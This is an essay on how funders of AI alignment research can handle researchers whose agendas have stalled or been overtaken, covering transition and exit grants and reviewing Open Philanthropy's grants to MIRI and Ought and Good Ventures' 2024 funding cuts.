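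Changing fields has drawbacks even at the start of a career. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,347 PhD applications to a large public research university in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*. Among applicants with similar grades and backgrounds, an average-sized pivot lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. Pivoters who enrolled took longer to graduate, but they published about as much as other students and were cited about as often.

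### How much money it takes to move a scientist

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated what scientists would want in return for changing topic. He used NIH calls for proposals that set aside money for particular subjects, and compared the funds on offer with each call's similarity to a scientist's previous work. Scientists were much more likely to apply for topics close to their own. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), money influenced their decisions far less.

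In Myers's data, moving a scientist one standard deviation further from her past work required a fourfold increase in the funding she could expect. An earlier version of his paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year. These moves were small. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, for whom one standard deviation is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next testing a DNA vaccine against SIV, a monkey virus related to HIV.

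An alignment funder shouldn't expect to pay four times as much for every change of agenda. Biologists may have to replace pieces of equipment that cost more than $100,000 each, whereas many alignment researchers can keep using the same computers. More importantly, Myers studied scientists who could continue their existing work. A researcher who already knows that her agenda is finished has much less to give up. Retraining her would still be expensive, and she may also prefer her old subject, which funding for retraining wouldn't change.

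More productive scientists applied for the targeted money, though, and Myers thinks this may have more than made up for the extra cost.

### Transition grants

A transition grant pays a researcher to move from one agenda to another. Suppose the leader of the lie-detector team wants to study how one AI system can monitor another, and needs nine months to learn the subject. The funder could give her £55,000: £45,000 for salary (£5,000 a month), £5,000 for computing and £5,000 for an established researcher's time. In return she would write up the old agenda, reproduce one important result in the new area and finish with a proposal.

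An ordinary one-year project grant would cost about the same but would suit her badly, because she would have to promise results in a subject she hasn't learned and would have only three months left for research after retraining. She might reasonably decide to apply for funding to work on lie detectors for another year instead.

Wang's advice to institutions supports this design. He told Physics World that they shouldn't assume a promising researcher will automatically thrive after a pivot, and suggested funding, protected time, or pairing her with an established scholar in the new field. Xiang and colleagues have some evidence for the pairing. In their data, the penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who published in their target field. The difference was statistically significant on two of their three measures of distance, but not on the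 main one. Applicants with such a recommendation may also have already done some work in the field, in which case a mentor assigned by a funder would help less.

Like a payment for stopping, the grant can tempt researchers to leave a sound agenda. It will also go to some who would have moved anyway. The funder can limit both problems by asking for evidence about the old agenda, such as the test it failed or the change in technology that made it irrelevant. The host's endorsement also needs some scrutiny, because the host gets free labour when someone else pays the researcher's salary. A host who has to contribute £5,000 of the £55,000 is more likely to turn down a weak candidate.

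Evidence about such grants is mostly anecdotal. In an online discussion about supporting newcomers, a researcher who had benefited from early-career funding recalled meeting many people with grants to retrain or change careers, especially from the Long-Term Future Fund. The researcher had no statistics but thought the grants had not yet produced field-changing work, and favoured a higher bar for awarding them. Another participant replied that few funders had seriously tried to give promising people the time and mentoring they needed. Most of these grants seem to have helped people enter alignment research, so they offer little evidence of how experienced researchers would use the money to change agendas within it.

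### Exit grants

Some researchers have no new agenda to move to, or would rather leave the field. Funders can offer them an exit grant, a final grant that gives them time to find other support or wind down their work.

Large foundations have procedures for ending support, mostly for whole programmes. The MacArthur Foundation's *Ending*, a guide for its staff, lists reasons that would cover both stalled and overtaken agendas, such as a strategy not producing results or the world changing so that the strategy can no longer succeed. If grantees can manage without the money, the foundation usually gives about a year's notice. If a sudden stop would harm them, it may plan an exit over two to three years. It can also fund a "legacy" phase of two to five years to preserve what the programme achieved and publish its lessons.

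The foundation's staff have to explain why they are ending the work, what it accomplished and how they know. They also assess the risk to grantees and identify organisations that have depended on the foundation for ten years or more. An alignment funder could cover the same questions about a single agenda in a few pages.

The foundation's timetable is probably too slow for research that a new generation of AI models can overtake within a year. A team could use the money to wind down instead of continuing the obsolete work. It could finish a useful dataset, hand its code to someone who will maintain it, publish a failure report and look for jobs.

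*When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?* (Bell, Teleki and Vazquez, 2026) recommends that funders explain at the outset what would make them leave, reduce support over at least a year where possible, and aim for exits that are "equitable, not equal". Suppose a funder gives £400,000 a year to each of two groups. One has a budget of £500,000 and would have to dismiss most of its staff if the money stopped. The other has a budget of £4 million and could absorb the loss with some notice. The first group might need half its usual grant, £200,000, for one more year, and the second might need no further money.

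These recommendations come from interviews, focus groups, published literature and the three authors' own experience in foundations, not from comparing organisations that received exit grants with others that didn't. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that warning grantees early can cause needless anxiety, while warning them late leaves them unable to plan.

Letting researchers start the exit themselves makes it much easier for them to be honest about a finished agenda. Suppose a researcher has a year and £60,000 left on her grant, and the funder pays £30,000 to people whose grants it decides not to renew. If she reports now that her agenda is finished, she may lose the £60,000 and not qualify for the £30,000. If she waits for the funder to notice, she gets both. A better rule would give her the £30,000 whoever raised the subject, and let her spend the remaining £60,000 on finding and starting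 other work. She would then receive £90,000 either way, without having to spend another year on a dead agenda to get it.

An exit grant this generous would attract people who have lost interest in their work. That may not matter much, because a funder probably gets little from a researcher who would rather be doing something else, and £30,000 could be cheaper than another two-year grant. But if colleagues see people with sound agendas taking the money, the funder should reduce the amount or ask for better evidence that the agenda is no longer productive.

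### Funding the person instead of the project

A funder could avoid much of this by supporting a researcher for several years and letting her choose what to work on. She could then change direction without breaching her grant, and she wouldn't need a new one if her agenda failed.

Retraining makes long grants particularly useful to people who pivot. Nine months of retraining takes up three-quarters of a one-year grant but only a quarter of a three-year grant. The biologist Carl Bergstrom gave Musser another reason. Funders who judge projects before they start favour work that is likely to succeed, so he would rather fund more people, let them follow their interests and evaluate them afterwards. As an example of the current attitude, he mentioned a European programme for high-risk research whose managers boasted that 80% of its projects had produced major advances.

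The Howard Hughes study is consistent with Bergstrom's argument. But Myers and Tham found that longer grants had an effect only on tenured professors, and an alignment researcher with a three-year grant and no permanent job still has to impress someone in year three. Bergstrom acknowledges that even forgiving colleagues would rather see a paper than hear about a gamble that didn't work out. How a funder evaluates researchers at the end of a grant therefore matters as much as how long the grant lasts.

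One participant in the discussion about newcomers suggested judging alignment researchers by how their thinking develops. An experienced researcher would lightly mentor each candidate for at least a year. Funders would then offer at least two years of support with few required outputs, and extend it if the candidate's thinking kept developing. They would value insightful criticism as much as constructive ideas, and put less weight on whether the candidate had a well-defined agenda.

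The proposal also suggests looking for candidates who keep asking why a question matters, what they could do if they had the answer, and whether there is a way around it. By that standard, a researcher makes progress when she drops her agenda because she has understood why it can't work, but not when she produces six papers without ever asking whether the method could work on a more capable model.

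In the same discussion, the proposer imagined giving each experienced researcher five "tokens", each good for two years of someone's funding with no questions asked. If 20 researchers received tokens and each recipient cost £60,000 a year, the scheme would cost £12 million and support 100 people. It would work quickly, and people who know the subject would make the choices, but newcomers would depend heavily on 20 individuals. A mentor who believes in an agenda may see a student's decision to leave it as confusion, so someone outside the agenda should have a say in whether the student's funding continues.

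One danger is that applicants learn to sound thoughtful, though they can't easily fake a year of conversations. Another is that a researcher drifts for years without testing anything. The funder could require her to write down every six months what she believes, what changed her mind and which test she will run next. It could also review her support in the second year and give her a year's notice if it decides to stop.

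### Reading a thin record

After a pivot, a researcher often applies for funding with one or two modest papers in her new area and competes with people who have worked there for five years. In Undark's *The Many Perils of the ‘Pivot Penalty’* (2025), the biologist Brandon Ogbunu accepts that some of the penalty for pivoting is fair, because newcomers have to learn a field's methods before they can contribute to it, but he wants evaluators to account for it when they judge performance. *Nature*'s editors went further in the passage quoted in Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, where they wanted researchers to be able to leave their specialism occasionally without harming their careers.

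Reviewers could begin by counting only the months in which the applicant could have produced something. Suppose established researchers in the area average four solid results in two years. Someone who spent the first nine months retraining had 15 productive months, enough for about 2.5 results at the same rate, so two or three would put her level with the others.

Her older work also contains information about her ability, and reviewers shouldn't ignore it just because the subject has gone out of date. Suppose she wrote six papers on her old agenda, which reviewers would score at 8 out of 10 for the quality of the research, and two on the new one, which they would score at 5. If an old paper tells them half as much about her future work as a new one, their estimate is

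(0.5 × 6 × 8 + 2 × 5) / (0.5 × 6 + 2) = 6.8

If she has moved so far that an old paper is only a tenth as informative, the estimate falls to 5.7. The weights are guesses, but writing them down forces reviewers to decide how much of her skill carries over. An interpretability researcher should keep most of the credit for her experiments if she moves to another problem in the same area, but much less if she moves into policy.

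Citation counts need similar care. In a study of 41 million papers that Musser describes, James Evans and colleagues found that researchers who used AI to write papers published over three times as many as those who didn't, while AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. Reviewers who count papers may therefore give an extra advantage to researchers who didn't change their agendas.

Funders should limit how often a researcher can receive the allowance, or someone who changes subject every year could keep claiming to be in her first nine months. A funder could grant it once every three years, and only to researchers who have written a dated explanation of their pivot. Reviewers should still rate a weak new project as weak. If the funder urgently wants a result by next summer, an established team may be the better choice. The allowance makes more sense when the funder is deciding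 whom to support for several years.

There is some evidence that ordinary reviewers mark risky work too harshly. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that among grants the NIH renewed, later patents cited publications from the riskier ones more often. If panels had applied the right standard, the riskier grants they renewed should have been about as useful as the rest. The finding covers all of their measures of risk, so it isn't specifically about pivots.

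### Will everyone move to the same place?

A transition grant makes it easier for researchers to switch to a fashionable agenda, so it could leave the funder with even more people working on its favourite agenda and nobody working on the alternatives.

This worry came up in 2024 over PIBBSS, a programme that helps academics from other disciplines apply their skills to AI safety. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor from MATS, a larger training programme, explained a $25,000 grant made through Manifund. The donor valued PIBBSS for supporting speculative basic research that might matter if mainstream methods fail, and observed that the large funders had moved towards applied work. One reservation was that PIBBSS might be pivoting towards mainstream interpretability, which the donor thought would be a mistake even if it attracted more funding.

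Nora Ammann, who had led PIBBSS until that June, replied that her thinking had started to change in the summer of 2023. After two years she wasn't entirely happy with the programme's research. She had seen intriguing theories come to nothing because the researchers developing them had no experimental results to guide their next steps. She wanted 10–15% of the fellows to do practical work on machine learning, and would start to worry if the share rose above 20%. Lucas Teixeira, the new research director, called the change an update to the founding vision. He preferred quick experiments himself, but didn't think his taste should shape the whole programme. He even saw a case for hosting more theoretical work now that MIRI had changed direction.

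These replies contain much of what a funder should ask for. Ammann traced the change to disappointment with PIBBSS's results, said when it happened, and described what would be lost if the change went too far. Someone following a fashion can usually explain why the new area is promising, but may struggle to say what went wrong with the old one or what result would have persuaded them to stay. The 20% ceiling is especially useful because outsiders can check it later. However, funders' preferences were changing over the same period, and Ammann gave this account after the donor had raised the concern, so a dated memo from 2023 would have been better evidence.

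A funder can also consider what a researcher would bring to an area. One PIBBSS mentor who worked on interpretability argued that the programme attracts people with unusual backgrounds who might not get into MATS, and who could bring new ideas to a crowded subject. This is a good reason for some people to join a popular area, but a weaker one for someone who plans to do what 20 teams are already doing and has less experience than any of them.

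Finally, the funder can offer the same £55,000 transition grant whichever agenda a researcher moves to, so that the grant doesn't push her towards the popular area. She will still think about who will pay her afterwards, so equal transition grants do little good if every later grant goes to one agenda.

Targeted money can also draw researchers to neglected subjects. According to Myers, NIH staff repeatedly said they used their special calls to fund areas where the agency had no active grants. An alignment funder could do the same by reserving some transition grants for areas that few people are entering. Myers's estimates suggest it might have to pay more for each move, but it would be funding research that the field wouldn't otherwise produce.

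### Keeping some unpopular agendas alive

Funding an unpopular agenda can make sense even if nobody thinks it is the best one. Suppose 20 teams are working independently towards a useful result in a popular area, and each has a 10% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A twenty-first team would add only 1.2 percentage points. If the last team in an unpopular area has a 3% chance of an equally valuable result, moving that team to the popular area would give up the 3% chance for a gain of 1.2 points.

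If the unpopular team's chance were below 1.2%, it should move to the popular area. The case for staying is also weaker if the popular area contains many separate problems, because the twenty-first team could then work on one that nobody has touched. So a funder needs to know how much the work of teams in a popular area overlaps, as well as how many teams there are.

Abandoning an area completely is risky because restarting it is expensive. If Myers is roughly right about how reluctant scientists are to move, a funder that lets the last three researchers leave may later have to offer several times as much to attract replacements, who will need time to learn what the old team knew. Paying £180,000 a year to keep three people at work might be reasonable insurance against this.

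That argument can't justify supporting every agenda the field has moved past. The researchers should be able to say what would have to happen for their agenda to matter again. The PIBBSS donor could say that basic research might prove critical if current methods stop working on more capable systems, or if there turns out to be more time than expected. A team building lie detectors for a type of model that nobody makes any more would need to explain why anyone might go back to making it. If it can't, the funder should help its members move to other agendas and keep the insurance money for something else.

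## How Open Philanthropy has handled stalled agendas

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy gave about $14.6 million in general support to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), although it had doubted the value of MIRI's research from the start. In December 2020, MIRI announced that its main line of research had largely failed. No later grant from Open Philanthropy to MIRI appears in the public record. Neither organisation seems to have explained why the grants ended, and there are plausible reasons besides a wish to punish MIRI for its honesty.

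### Paying for research it doubted

Before making its first grant to MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy closely evaluated the quality of MIRI's research. MIRI submitted five recent results from Agent Foundations, a highly theoretical agenda about how to design AI systems that reason reliably. Four technical advisers and eight academics shared the reviewing. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

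They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress. The five results together looked like one to three years' work by an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student. The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that Open Philanthropy thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI in that time. It could therefore already see one way the agenda might be overtaken.

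Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but settled on a single grant of $500,000. It worried that its reviewers might be wrong, because few people were qualified to judge the work and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also valued MIRI's early writing on the alignment problem and its attention to how standard approaches could fail. Part of the grant was thanks for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

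MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, and they weren't. But MIRI expected that reaction whether or not it had made substantial progress, so the correct prediction didn't help Open Philanthropy judge whether it had.

Open Philanthropy also said it would probably renew the grant after a year. To continue funding MIRI after two years, it would want a stronger case for Agent Foundations that was easier to evaluate, impressive results from a newer agenda on machine learning, or some other new benefit. These conditions resembled milestones, but they were vague enough that Open Philanthropy and MIRI could easily have disagreed about whether MIRI had met them.

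The renewal came in October 2017 and was much larger than the first grant. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the renewal mainly to a very positive review of a single piece of work, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The reviewer was an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Most of the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now had better grounds for thinking that MIRI's research might prove extremely valuable, which is a typical argument for hits-based giving.

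| Year | Amount | Length | Published reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | A long assessment with strong reservations |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | One very positive review, despite continuing scepticism |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Much the same pros and cons, with a committee setting the amount |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The same as in 2019 |

Open Philanthropy's explanations became shorter as the grants grew. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* refers readers to earlier accounts and explains in a few sentences that a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy repeated this explanation almost word for word for the 2020 grant, which was 15 times the size of the first grant. It didn't publish a new assessment of the research or state whether MIRI had met the conditions from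 2016.

When MIRI (2020) announced that grant in April, it calculated that Open Philanthropy would give it $4.38 million a year for two years, including the rest of the 2019 grant. This was about 60% of its expected budget.

### What MIRI admitted

By then, MIRI had changed agendas once with Open Philanthropy's money. In 2017, it began new projects that aimed to build powerful AI on foundations other than the usual machine learning methods, so that people could understand and align it more easily. The grants were for general support, so MIRI didn't need to renegotiate a list of promised results. A researcher funded on the terms DSIT publishes would have needed a signed variation to make the same change.

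In December 2019, MIRI reported that it had made steady progress on the new projects but was disappointed with the concrete results. The $7.7 million grant followed four months later, so some public bad news evidently didn't prevent a large renewal. In a much gloomier report a year after the first, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

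Soares wasn't sure whether the researchers had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. If the people running a project can't tell poor work from a false hypothesis, a funder reading their final report probably can't either. Soares also thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon very powerful AI might arrive. Someone who expected to have another 50 years might have accepted the same rate of progress.

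Some staff left MIRI because its new direction suited them less well. Others tried to rescue the 2017 projects or moved to different experiments. The leadership began looking for a new strategy but didn't promise to find one.

MIRI was candid in the announcement about the project's failure but included very little that other researchers could use. It kept most of this research private by default, partly for fear of helping people build dangerous AI. MIRI disclosed the project's general aim and its leaders' loss of hope, but not which ideas they had tried or where those ideas failed, so another team could have repeated the same mistakes without knowing it.

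MIRI's finances also made it easier to be honest. That year it had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others, and it expected another year of money from the Open Philanthropy grant. It decided not to hold a fundraiser that winter and to wait until its plans were more solid before making its case to donors, which a researcher with two months of salary left couldn't have done.

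In the same announcement, MIRI reported a new award of $563,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is part of the $903,000. The evaluators may not have known how badly the main projects were going when they recommended the award, so it is only weak evidence that funders will support a group that admits failure.

Five years later, in a discussion of a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), a reader asked which of its failed projects had been justified given what it knew at the time. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, named a research push that he dated to 2020 and 2021. It had produced essentially nothing, but he still considered it "absolutely the right bet". He was right to judge the decision separately from its outcome. He added that MIRI seemed fairly well calibrated about its projects' chances, but he didn't point to any recorded predictions, so donors had to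 take his word for it. He also said that MIRI mainly sought donors who would accept experiments with a small chance of success and wouldn't expect a detailed justification for each one.

### Why the grants may have ended

MIRI spread Open Philanthropy's money over 2020 and 2021 in its calculation, so a renewal would normally have been due around the end of 2021, but there is no sign of one. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) — Total Funding Raised*, a compilation of uncertain reliability, also dates the support to 2016–2020 and puts it at about $14.8 million. That total matches the four grants in the table plus $150,000 from Open Philanthropy to help programmers and other technical people move into AI safety.

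MIRI may not have needed another grant. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced two gifts in May 2021, five months after the admission. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave $15.6 million. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of that a year until 2024, and the rest from 2025. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave almost $4.4 million.

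Including the second year of Open Philanthropy's money, MIRI had about $11.3 million available for 2021 from these three donors. Even if it had spent $7.5 million, the top of its planned range, it would have had $3.8 million left. The anonymous donor's next $2.5 million would have brought that to $6.3 million for 2022, more than the roughly $5.4 million MIRI spent that year. These figures exclude MIRI's existing reserves and its other donors.

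The calculation shows that MIRI could afford to go without a renewal, but not that it chose to. Open Philanthropy might have turned it down or privately told it not to apply, possibly for reasons other than the failed research. MIRI had become deeply pessimistic about almost every alignment proposal, including the popular ones, and didn't yet have a new plan, so a funder might reasonably wait for one.

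MIRI's eventual plan raised a different problem. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had complained that MIRI often communicated in an idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way, which made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. In 2023, MIRI made communication one of its top priorities. Someone at Open Philanthropy could have admired MIRI's honesty about its research and still not wanted to fund its new work.

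### New work and old donors

Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, explained the change in a MIRI strategy update. He thought it very unlikely that alignment research anywhere would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. But the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI would now seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI and tell a wide audience why it thought one was necessary. It would continue some research.

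MIRI had changed course several times before. It was founded in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, and turned to alignment around 2003, after Yudkowsky realised that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee better morals. In Bourgon's update, staff member Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the latest change. She thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and that technical work to support regulation would be more useful than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A funder that wanted to reward a good pivot would have had to take a side in that dispute.

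At the end of 2024, MIRI wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that it had $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It didn't know how many of the funders who had backed its alignment research in 2019 would support its new strategy, but it thought raising money might become easier because the case for that strategy was simpler. Nothing in the post suggested that any particular funder had refused.

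MIRI tested the question a year later with its first fundraiser since 2019. MIRI (2025) set a target of $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and repeated its doubts about past funders. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI raised $3.4 million. That was 57% of the target, but still the most a MIRI fundraiser had ever brought in. Returning donors gave 62% of the $1.8 million from individuals, which means many of MIRI's earlier supporters were willing to pay for the new work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also funded MIRI under both strategies.

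The shortfall is therefore poor evidence that donors were punishing MIRI. The target was ambitious, and cryptocurrency prices had fallen for much of the autumn, which may have hurt some of MIRI's traditional supporters.

Early in 2026, MIRI received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose money had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. MIRI named Moskovitz as the donor and didn't mention Coefficient Giving or give a reason for his gift. Nothing connects the gift to the December 2020 admission. Moskovitz may have liked the new strategy, or thought that any group warning about AI deserved more money.

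The gift shows that the person behind MIRI's former largest funder was still willing to support it after it admitted failure. But the gift came more than five years later, and MIRI had relied on other people's gifts in the meantime. An independent researcher deciding whether to report a failing agenda can't take much comfort from that.

### Ought, a change that led to a company

Ought, another of Open Philanthropy's technical grantees, also changed what it did. It studied factored cognition, which means breaking a difficult question into small pieces that people or AI systems can work on separately. If this worked, people might be able to supervise an AI system on problems too complex for them to check as a whole.

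Open Philanthropy first supported Ought in May 2018. It planned to check in once a year, less often than under the six-monthly policy Davis described, by phoning Ought's founder Andreas Stuhlmüller and reviewing any new papers, code and online write-ups. It also published questions to revisit at follow-up. In 2019 it gave another $1 million over two years, and its *Ought — General Support (2020)* records a further $1,593,333. Open Philanthropy left the size of that grant to the committee that set the later MIRI grants.

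Ought then put more of its effort into Elicit, an AI assistant that helps researchers search and review scientific papers. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Ought presented Elicit as an application of factored cognition, because people could supervise the steps of its reasoning instead of only judging its answers. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had turned Elicit into a public benefit corporation, sold the new company the intellectual property and moved most of its staff there. An independent board that included Christiano approved the sale using an outside valuation, and Ought kept a stake in the company. Data Phoenix's *Elicit becomes a public benefit corporation after raising $9M in seed funding* reports that the venture capital firm Fifty Years led the seed round.

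Whether this was a pivot depends on how much of the original agenda survived in the product. Ought never announced that factored cognition had failed. The public facts fit both its own account, in which an idea moved from experiments into practice, and a more sceptical one, in which a research group became a software company because software was what people would pay for.

Open Philanthropy's public list shows no grants to Ought after the one in 2020. As with MIRI, neither side seems to have explained why. By 2023 the people doing the work had $9 million from investors, which is encouraging for researchers whose new direction produces something to sell. If Ought had found only that people can't usefully divide up difficult questions, it would have had no product to attract a venture capital firm, and might have needed Open Philanthropy's help much more.

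### An exit grant without a reason

In October 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded $1,866,559 to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy and helps build the field of AI safety. Open Philanthropy called this an exit grant and expected it to cover about a year of operations. The nonprofit had received its previous grant six months earlier.

A year is a decent amount of time to find other donors, and the MacArthur Foundation usually gives the same notice to grantees who can manage without its money. Other funders could therefore reasonably copy how Open Philanthropy ended its support. But Open Philanthropy didn't say why it ended it. The centre might have found other donors, or the two organisations might have disagreed about strategy. Nothing in the announcement suggests that a research agenda had stalled, so we can't tell from this case whether Open Philanthropy offers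 exit grants to researchers who report failure.

The lack of a stated reason could harm the grantee, because another funder that sees the words "exit grant" learns that the largest funder in the field is leaving and may guess that the work was bad. Publishing the reason would help a grantee that had done nothing wrong, but it would hurt one whose work had disappointed. If funders publish only flattering reasons, readers will soon assume the work was bad whenever a funder gives no reason.

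### The 2024 withdrawal

Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, stopped funding several kinds of work in 2024. It said the cuts came to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It had expanded so quickly that its leaders no longer had time to engage with everything they funded. It apologised for any harm to grantees and said the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work".

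Good Ventures made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff. In its announcement, Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the unpleasant surprise and for not anticipating it better. It warned that relying so heavily on one donor was a structural risk. It also expected to set a higher bar for recommending grants that would take up much of Good Ventures' time.

Neither announcement listed the areas that had lost funding. Open Philanthropy gave research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration as one example of a new area that Good Ventures wouldn't support. A commenter added work on wild animals and invertebrates such as shrimp. According to an account in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the research group Rethink Priorities lost support for invertebrate and wild animal projects, and probably a significant amount for work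 on digital minds. Another funder promised to support its insect work until the end of 2026.

On the forum, a commenter whose name no longer appears, but whom others addressed as Dustin, explained the decision further. He said he had first tried to remove only particular grants, but his impressions when a grant was made didn't predict well enough which ones he would later disagree with, so he cut whole categories. He chose areas where he had little conviction and expected the most trouble, including stress and demands on his attention as well as bad publicity.

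Cutting grants by category saves time, but it ignores how each grantee behaved. A researcher who had tested her ideas carefully and reported every setback lost her funding along with one who had hidden setbacks. Such cuts weaken any promise to reward candour, because a researcher has to trust that the funder will still be interested in her subject when she next applies.

In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, claims that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He says good projects that posed little reputational risk could miss out because staff had too few chances to argue for them with the donor. The hosts warn that the episode is rather one-sided. In the forum discussion, Moskovitz objected that "PR risk" described his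 reasons too narrowly. But he accepted that his decisions had had "a chilling effect", relying on Habryka's account of how people felt, and said he hadn't intended this and would try to reduce it.

People who hesitate to say controversial things to a funder may also hesitate to tell it that one of its favourite agendas is failing. Nobody in that discussion gave an example of a researcher who had done so, and neither Habryka's criticisms nor Moskovitz's replies were mainly about stalled agendas.

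Good Ventures partly reversed the decision. On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider its recommendations on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of grants for right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas. This was good news for the people who had stayed, but may have come too late for those who had moved to other subjects.

The episode also makes it harder to tell why researchers change agendas. Someone who stopped studying digital minds in early 2025 may have concluded that her methods couldn't answer the question, or she may have lost her funding.

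### Paying to hear that it was wrong

In one unusual case, Open Philanthropy offered money for changing its own mind. Its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, the $225,000 essay competition in which Manifund's entrants sold shares, asked for work that would influence its views on the risks of AI. According to Berger and Oehlsen, the top prize went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly challenged Open Philanthropy's thinking at the time.

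A funder that pays people to disagree with it is less likely to punish a grantee for bringing unwelcome news. Berger and Oehlsen write that Open Philanthropy deliberately supported researchers who disagreed about the dangers of AI and what to do about them. They mention two groups it had funded whose studies pointed in opposite directions on whether language models make biological attacks easier.

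However, an essayist who attacks the funder's opinions risks much less than a grantee who reports that her own project has failed. The essayist can go back to her usual work if she doesn't win a prize, while the grantee is giving the funder a reason to stop paying her. Berger and Oehlsen also don't describe any grant that Open Philanthropy made or cancelled because of the winning paper, so it is hard to judge how much the contest changed.

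A funder could run a similar contest with prizes for the best argument that it should stop funding one of its current agendas. People who had worked on the agenda would have the best evidence, and some would enter if the funder promised not to hold a win against them when their grants came up for renewal. Researchers competing for the same funding would enter too, so the judges would need to reward evidence about the agenda and ignore whether the entrant stood to gain.

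### What the public record leaves out

Open Philanthropy's public database lists the grants it made, but not which grantees asked for a renewal and didn't get one, or which ones never asked because someone had advised them not to.

Suppose ten grantees told their investigators that their agendas had stalled, and Open Philanthropy renewed four, declined three, and never heard from the other three because they found jobs and didn't apply. An outsider would see four further grants and six that had ended. She couldn't tell the refusals from the departures, or know that any of the ten had reported a problem. Even with all ten histories, she couldn't measure how much reporting a stall hurt a grantee's chances of renewal without also knowing how often Open Philanthropy renewed grantees who had stalled but didn't report it.

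Check-ins are also private. Under the same written policy, one investigator could have encouraged a researcher to abandon a poor idea and assured her of funding for the next one, while another may have listened politely and then lowered the chance of renewal without telling the researcher. Staff and grantees may remember these conversations, but grantees who hope for another grant have a reason not to complain publicly about the last one.

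The published grant pages are also selective. Grantees often reviewed them in advance, which can correct errors but may discourage criticism. The 2016 page on MIRI shows that Open Philanthropy could still be blunt, but it never published anything comparable about the much larger grants that followed. Outsiders can therefore read in detail why it doubted Agent Foundations in 2016, but not what it thought of MIRI in 2021, when MIRI had just given up its main research.

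In MIRI's case, one further fact would remove much of the uncertainty: whether it asked Open Philanthropy for another grant after the 2020 one.
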